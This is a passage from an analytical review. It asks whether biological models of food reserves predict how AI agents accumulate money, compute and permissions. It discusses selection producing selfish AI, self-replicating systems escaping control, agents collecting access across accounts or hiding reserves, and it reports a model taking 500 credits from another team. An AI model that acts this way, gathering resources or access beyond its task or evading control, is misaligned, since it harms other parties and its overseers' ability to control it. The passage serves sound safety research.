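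A model that copies common advice about saving can hold the same reserve as one that saves to insure against uncertainty. A model might keep six months of expenses in cash because many financial guides recommend it, and that could be a good reserve for an ordinary household. The difference would show only if the model's income became much more or less reliable and it still kept six months.

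## How far the biological findings carry over to AI

Natural selection may have given people some of their fear of running out of resources, so if language models pick up saving habits from people, evolution could influence AI indirectly. Researchers disagree about whether selection will also act on AI systems directly and favour those that grab and keep resources. If it does, AI systems may come to behave like organisms. Otherwise, the biology is useful only where an agent faces the same kind of problem as an animal.

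### Will selection make AI systems selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will produce selfish AI systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers copy and modify the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents available to beat their rivals, and expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by morality.

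Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet the three conditions but think this proves much less. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models. They call this domestication, which can still be dangerous. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But competition doesn't have to reward dangerous traits. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become safer, partly because accidents drive customers away.

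Eric Drexler reaches a similar view in *The Resource Frame* by looking at training, which adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at tasks and does not include the model's own survival in the objective. An animal has to stay alive continuously to pass anything on, whereas a model can sit unused for a month and work as well as before.

Domestication is a weaker safeguard against accumulation than against aggression, because breeders often want a surplus. A beekeeper who breeds from the most productive colonies selects for bees that store more honey than they need. A company that keeps whichever trading agent earns the most does something similar. The owner gets the money, but the agent still tends to gather it and may do so in ways that harm other people.

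Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, criticise the domestication argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without humans. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why they think breeding could fail. Farmers selected animals for traits that left human control intact, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive them and escape. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

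Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a bank account and access to other computers has many more ways to cause trouble. Boudry's better argument is that thousands of users adapting models to their own tastes are still breeders, even when some have bad intentions, and their different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction.

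The two sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control over their reproduction eventually, and in *What Does AI Want?* supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable criteria for deciding when a system is capable enough of evolving to need such controls.

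Even if Hendrycks is right that selection will favor selfish AI systems, it doesn't follow that they would keep large reserves. Boudry describes Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, as they do in nature, but a parasite lives off what others have and doesn't need to store anything. Natural selection also produced the great tit, which gets through the winter with little fat and no hidden food. Selection for selfishness would make AI systems compete for resources, but the size of their reserves would still depend on how much a reserve helps them and what they lose by holding it.

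### Acquiring resources without an evolved drive

Boudry and Friederich leave the instrumental argument out of their paper, so refuting Hendrycks's argument wouldn't refute Omohundro's or Bostrom's. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), the classical view treats instrumental goals as structural properties of optimisation, which don't require an evolved drive.

Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that act on final goals, but denies that every capable system must do so. A model can answer questions or compare plans without pursuing anything of its own between requests. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and concludes that the instrumental argument fails for real agents, because realistic decisions involve too many interacting variables for any computer to work out a complete utility function.

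That conclusion is too strong. An agent can notice that it is 500 credits short without having a complete account of what it values, and the model GLM-5.1 took exactly that amount from another team. Heylighen's objection is more persuasive against the idea that an agent will use every available resource for a single purpose, which would require far more planning.

Drexler acknowledges that models can also learn the same behaviour by imitating human text, and Heylighen adds that this text teaches them human values too. Drexler expects learned patterns to be easier to change than basic drives, because they depend on context. Whether a model is imitating or planning matters for predicting what it will do, because an imitator's behaviour should depend on how people describe its situation, and a planner's on the situation itself.

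### Comparing the conditions

The table sets the biological predictions beside their closest counterparts for an AI agent.

| Condition | Biological prediction | Support | AI counterpart | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of shortages | More frequent shortages call for a larger reserve | Consistent in models; mostly favourable in birds, though few tests separate uncertainty from scarcity | Outages, budget cuts, limits on use | Yes, if a shortage harms the task |
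| Length of shortages | Longer shortages call for a larger reserve, up to a point | Clear in models; few direct tests | Days without power, money or permission | Partly, because many agents can pause |
| Carrying cost | The cheaper a reserve is to hold, the larger it should be | Strong for fat, especially in great tits | Fees, upkeep, risk of detection | Yes, but only if the cost counts in the agent's goal |
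| Theft and decay | Heavy losses make storing pointless | Good in models; field estimates of losses vary widely | Hacking, expiry, withdrawn permissions | Differs by resource |
| Shape of the payoff | Reserves help most when running out is a disaster and a surplus adds little | Strong in theory; most tests of the related rule about gambling failed | A fixed task, or open-ended profit | For fixed tasks only |
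| Length of horizon | Storing pays only if the owner lives to use the store | Mainly models | Length of the assignment | Weakly for short tasks, better for long ones |
| Shared or individual risk | Shared risk favours hedging by a lineage | Strong in theory; good in a fungus experiment | Many copies with the same weakness | The risk does; the hedging may not |

The biggest difference is that a tit with no fat dies overnight, while an agent that runs out of computing time is often only delayed. Its operator can save its work, wait a week for more computing time and start again. Such an agent needs a reserve only if delay is harmful, as it would be for one that runs a hospital's power supply or has an hour left before a deadline. Designers could therefore reduce the motive for stockpiling by making it easy for agents to stop and resume.

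A reserve is more useful to an agent that works for longer, because the agent is more likely to meet a shortage. If shortages begin about once every 50 days, an agent has a 2% chance of meeting one during a one-day task and an 87% chance over 100 days. Building a reserve also takes effort at the start, which is worthwhile only on a long assignment.

The comparison with birds fails almost completely for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, because the agent never reaches a point where having more is a burden.

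### Money, computing capacity and access rights

Money is the easiest of the three to store. A bank balance takes almost no effort to guard, loses value slowly through inflation and may earn interest. If interest exceeds inflation, the stored money gains value, whereas carrying fat is always a burden to a bird. The main drawback of saving money is that it can't be spent on something useful now. Law and supervision may add other drawbacks. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a test of agents that trade, set wages and allocate resources, defines economic safety as pursuing an objective without breaking rules on matters such as fairness and the use of data. An agent could meet that definition and still accumulate cash, because a large balance is usually legal.

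Computing capacity is closer to perishable food. An agent can't save an idle server hour for next week, and a rented machine usually costs as much idle as busy. An agent that owns its machines avoids rent, but the machines use power and become outdated. These carrying costs should keep spare capacity fairly small if the agent pays them from the budget it needs for its task. That limit disappears if the bill goes to a department whose spending doesn't count in the agent's goal. Prepaid computing credits are more like money until they expire.

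Access rights, such as passwords and permissions, have no good counterpart in fat or seeds. Using one doesn't use it up, and holding a thousand takes little more storage than holding one. A second password for the same account adds little, but a password for a different account opens new options, so an agent unsure what it will need has a reason to collect many kinds. Access rights also tend to disappear suddenly, since an administrator can cancel all of an agent's permissions in a second, whereas thieves empty a willow tit's hiding places one by one. The risk of losing everything at once may give an agent a reason to acquire permissions through several separate accounts, which would be a serious security concern.

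This analysis supports the usual practice of giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current task. Holding a permission has no natural drawback, so someone has to impose a limit from outside.

### When holding more is nearly free

Digital reserves are easy to hold, so AI systems lack much of what keeps birds lean. How worrying that is depends on how often very long shortages occur. The reserve equation assumes that an interruption is equally likely to end at any moment, which makes very long shortages rare. The best reserve therefore grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the burden of holding it falls. Very long computer outages and funding crises may be more common than the equation implies.

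Suppose instead that the chance of an interruption outlasting the reserve is 1/(1 + R)², where R is the number of average-length interruptions the reserve can cover. The average length is the same as before, but a few interruptions are extremely long. The table shows the best R in each case, starting with the original example, where a bird should carry a reserve of 3.7.

| Carrying cost | Very long shortages are rare | Very long shortages are more common |
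|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| A hundredth of that | 8.3 | 19 |
| A ten-thousandth of that | 12.9 | 92 |
| None | No limit | No limit |

When a reserve is as burdensome to carry as a bird's, the possibility of very long shortages slightly lowers the best reserve. When the burden is ten thousand times smaller, the same possibility multiplies the best reserve by seven. Biologists have had little reason to study reserves this large, because an animal carrying supplies for 92 average shortages would be unable to move. The moderate reserves of real birds are therefore weak evidence that an agent with a much smaller storage burden would also keep moderate reserves.

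An agent may still stop acquiring resources early if getting one more unit takes effort that it could better use elsewhere. But this limit weakens as agents become faster and more capable, and it gives the agent no reason to return what it already has.

### Many copies of one model

Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, and they share the same weaknesses. A faulty update or a newly discovered trick for getting past the model's safeguards can affect all of them on the same day, much as a drought can affect all of a plant's seedlings. In Frank's terms, the correlation between the copies' outcomes is close to 1 for such failures.

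Shared risk greatly increases the reserve a group needs. Suppose 100 copies each have a 2% chance of needing ten emergency credits on a given day. If these needs arise independently, a common pool of 70 credits is enough on 99.9% of days. If one fault affects every copy at once, they need 1,000 credits. An operator can therefore shrink the reserve by making the copies less alike or running them on separate systems, and may prefer that to letting each copy keep its own supply.

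Bet hedging may not carry over to AI copies that each maximize their own average return. Suppose a company divides its money equally among 1,000 copies of an AI every month. A risky method doubles the money in nine months out of ten and loses everything in the tenth, and all copies using it win or lose together. A safe method leaves the money unchanged. If each copy maximizes the average return on its own share, they will all choose the risky method, which multiplies the money by 1.8 on average, compared with 1 for the safe method. The company will then lose everything in the first bad month.

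If the company reinvests everything, then under Kelly's rule 800 copies should take the risk and 200 should play safe. The fund then grows by about 45% a month in the long run, although its average monthly multiple drops from 1.8 to 1.64. But something has to bring about that split. The company could assign the methods, or developers could train the copies on the long-run growth of the whole fund. Copies that cared about the fund might also arrange the split themselves. Being identical doesn't give them a motive to do so, just as a desert seed has no motive of its own for staying dormant.

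Selection could produce hedging too, if each model version survived or disappeared according to how all its copies together fared over many rounds. Developers usually compare versions by their average score on a set of tests instead, which favours the highest average and so would reject a true bet hedger. Copies of a language model vary in their output because generating text involves chance. As with the fruit flies, this variation isn't evidence of hedging unless someone shows that selection or design favoured it.

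### Goals with a target level

If cheap storage removes the natural limit on reserves, designers could try to build one into an AI system's goals. Roland Pihlakas has proposed homeostatic goals, which have a target level, so that too much is as bad as too little. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta recommend such targets for needs like those of an organism, and diminishing returns for open-ended means such as money. They also plan a test with goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes.

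A simple homeostatic goal penalises the square of each variable's distance from its target. An agent that is ten units over on one variable loses 100 points, but one that is one unit over on each of ten variables loses only 10. Agents with this goal therefore have a strong reason to correct large errors and no reason to push one variable to an extreme. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) applied the idea to agents that moved around a grid to keep several internal stocks near their targets. An agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful did badly because its other stocks ran down.

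Stating a target doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave language models their targets and penalties in plain text, and the models sometimes far exceeded the targets anyway. Developers would probably have to train the goal into a system, then check that the system keeps pursuing it over long tasks.

Even a goal that works as intended may not limit reserves. Willow tits keep their body fat low while hiding tens of thousands of seeds in the trees. Similarly, an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could fill a warehouse with wire to make sure it can replace any that go missing. Its target limits only the number of paperclips in the bin. Diminishing returns on wire would help, but they set a firm limit only if acquiring or holding wire also has some disadvantage for the agent.

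Critics have raised a related objection, that an agent designed to limit its own effort may build a helper without that limit. Suppose the paperclip agent dislikes effort, so it doesn't guard the bin. It could start a copy of itself that lacks this dislike. The copy would work constantly to raise the chance of keeping 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%, while the original agent would spend almost no effort.

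A defender of homeostatic goals can reply that an agent with several targets would object if the helper's work pushed its other variables away from their targets. This works for side effects that the targets cover. But if the helper cuts down a forest to build walls around the bin, an agent with no target for forests has no reason to object. And a helper that shared all the agent's targets might still go to great lengths to make sure that no variable ever left its target.

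Penalising the total resources held by the agent and by anything it creates would be more direct, because moving a reserve to a helper would not reduce the penalty. This would discourage an AI system from hoarding in roughly the way that the risk of attack by hawks discourages great tits from carrying extra fat. However, developers would have to decide what counts as holding a resource, and an agent that could hide its reserves from them would escape the penalty. In the meantime, homeostatic goals are a reasonable way to reduce the motive for accumulation, but their safety depends on what the targets leave out.

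### An experiment that could settle some of this

No existing experiment varies the conditions in the table while keeping an agent's goal fixed, but researchers have built most of the parts needed for one. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for instance, simulated agents have an energy level, random accidents leave them unable to move, and the simulation ends if either agent's energy falls too low.

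In a suitable test, an agent could run a computer service for 200 days. Its only goal is to keep the service going until the end, and leftover credits count for nothing. The service uses ten credits a day. On ordinary days the agent can order as many credits as it likes, but about once every 50 days deliveries stop for an average of three days. If the service runs out of credits, it fails permanently. Each stored credit also adds a 1 in 60,000 chance per day that the whole system crashes permanently, which represents the risk from the hawk.

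The reserve equation gives approximate predictions for different versions:

| Version | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| Standard | 111 credits |
| Interruptions twice as frequent | 131 credits |
| Interruptions twice as long | 180 credits |
| Storage ten times as dangerous | 42 credits |
| Storage ten times as dangerous, interruptions twice as long | 42 credits |
| Storage with no danger | No limit |

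Researchers should calculate the exact best rule for each version by working backwards from day 200. Small departures from that rule shouldn't count for much, because in the standard version, holding 131 credits instead of 111 lowers the chance of lasting 200 days only from about 63% to 61%. Large differences are more informative, and a dozen runs of each version would probably be enough to detect the difference between 111 and 180 credits unless the agents were very inconsistent.

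Modeling theft requires a second place to store credits. Credits in this outside store would not add to the danger of a crash, but a rival program would take a share of them every day. Each order would also carry a slight risk, as each foraging trip does for a bird. The agent should use the outside store when theft is light and switch to the secure store, despite the danger of a crash, when theft is heavy. Simulated birds likewise switched from hidden seeds to body fat when theft was heavy.

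Another version would keep the same interruptions but announce each one a day ahead. A planner should then store little until the warning and order a lot when it comes. This would separate uncertainty from scarcity more cleanly than most of the bird experiments did, because the supply is the same with and without the warning.

The instrumental argument would be weaker if capable agents kept no reserve even when storage was harmless and interruptions were frequent. Researchers would first have to confirm that the agents could work out the benefit of a reserve when asked, since otherwise the agents might have kept none only because they couldn't calculate its value. If agents held 500 credits where 42 was best, that would be evidence against the view that AI systems will be harmless because they lack evolved drives. The evidence would be stronger if agents with enough credits of their own broke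 a rule to take another team's.

If the agents kept the same reserves however shortages, danger and theft changed, the biological models would be a poor guide to their behavior. When storage is ten times as dangerous, longer interruptions should not change the best reserve, though common sense about saving suggests holding more. An agent that holds more in that case is probably copying people. So is one that saves more when the instructions call the credits "savings", even though the odds are the same. The instructions should avoid words like "survive" and "die", which made earlier experiments hard to interpret.

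Testing the dispute about selection would require a further stage, run in a sealed simulation. Agents in one set would copy themselves automatically, with slight changes, whenever they had enough credits. In a second set, people would choose which agents to copy, based on how well they ran the service. If Hendrycks is right, the agents that copy themselves will come to take credits from one another and neglect the service. If the agents chosen by people did the same, Boudry and Friederich's confidence in domestication would be misplaced. If neither group did, competition would look less dangerous than Hendrycks fears, at least over the number of generations simulated.
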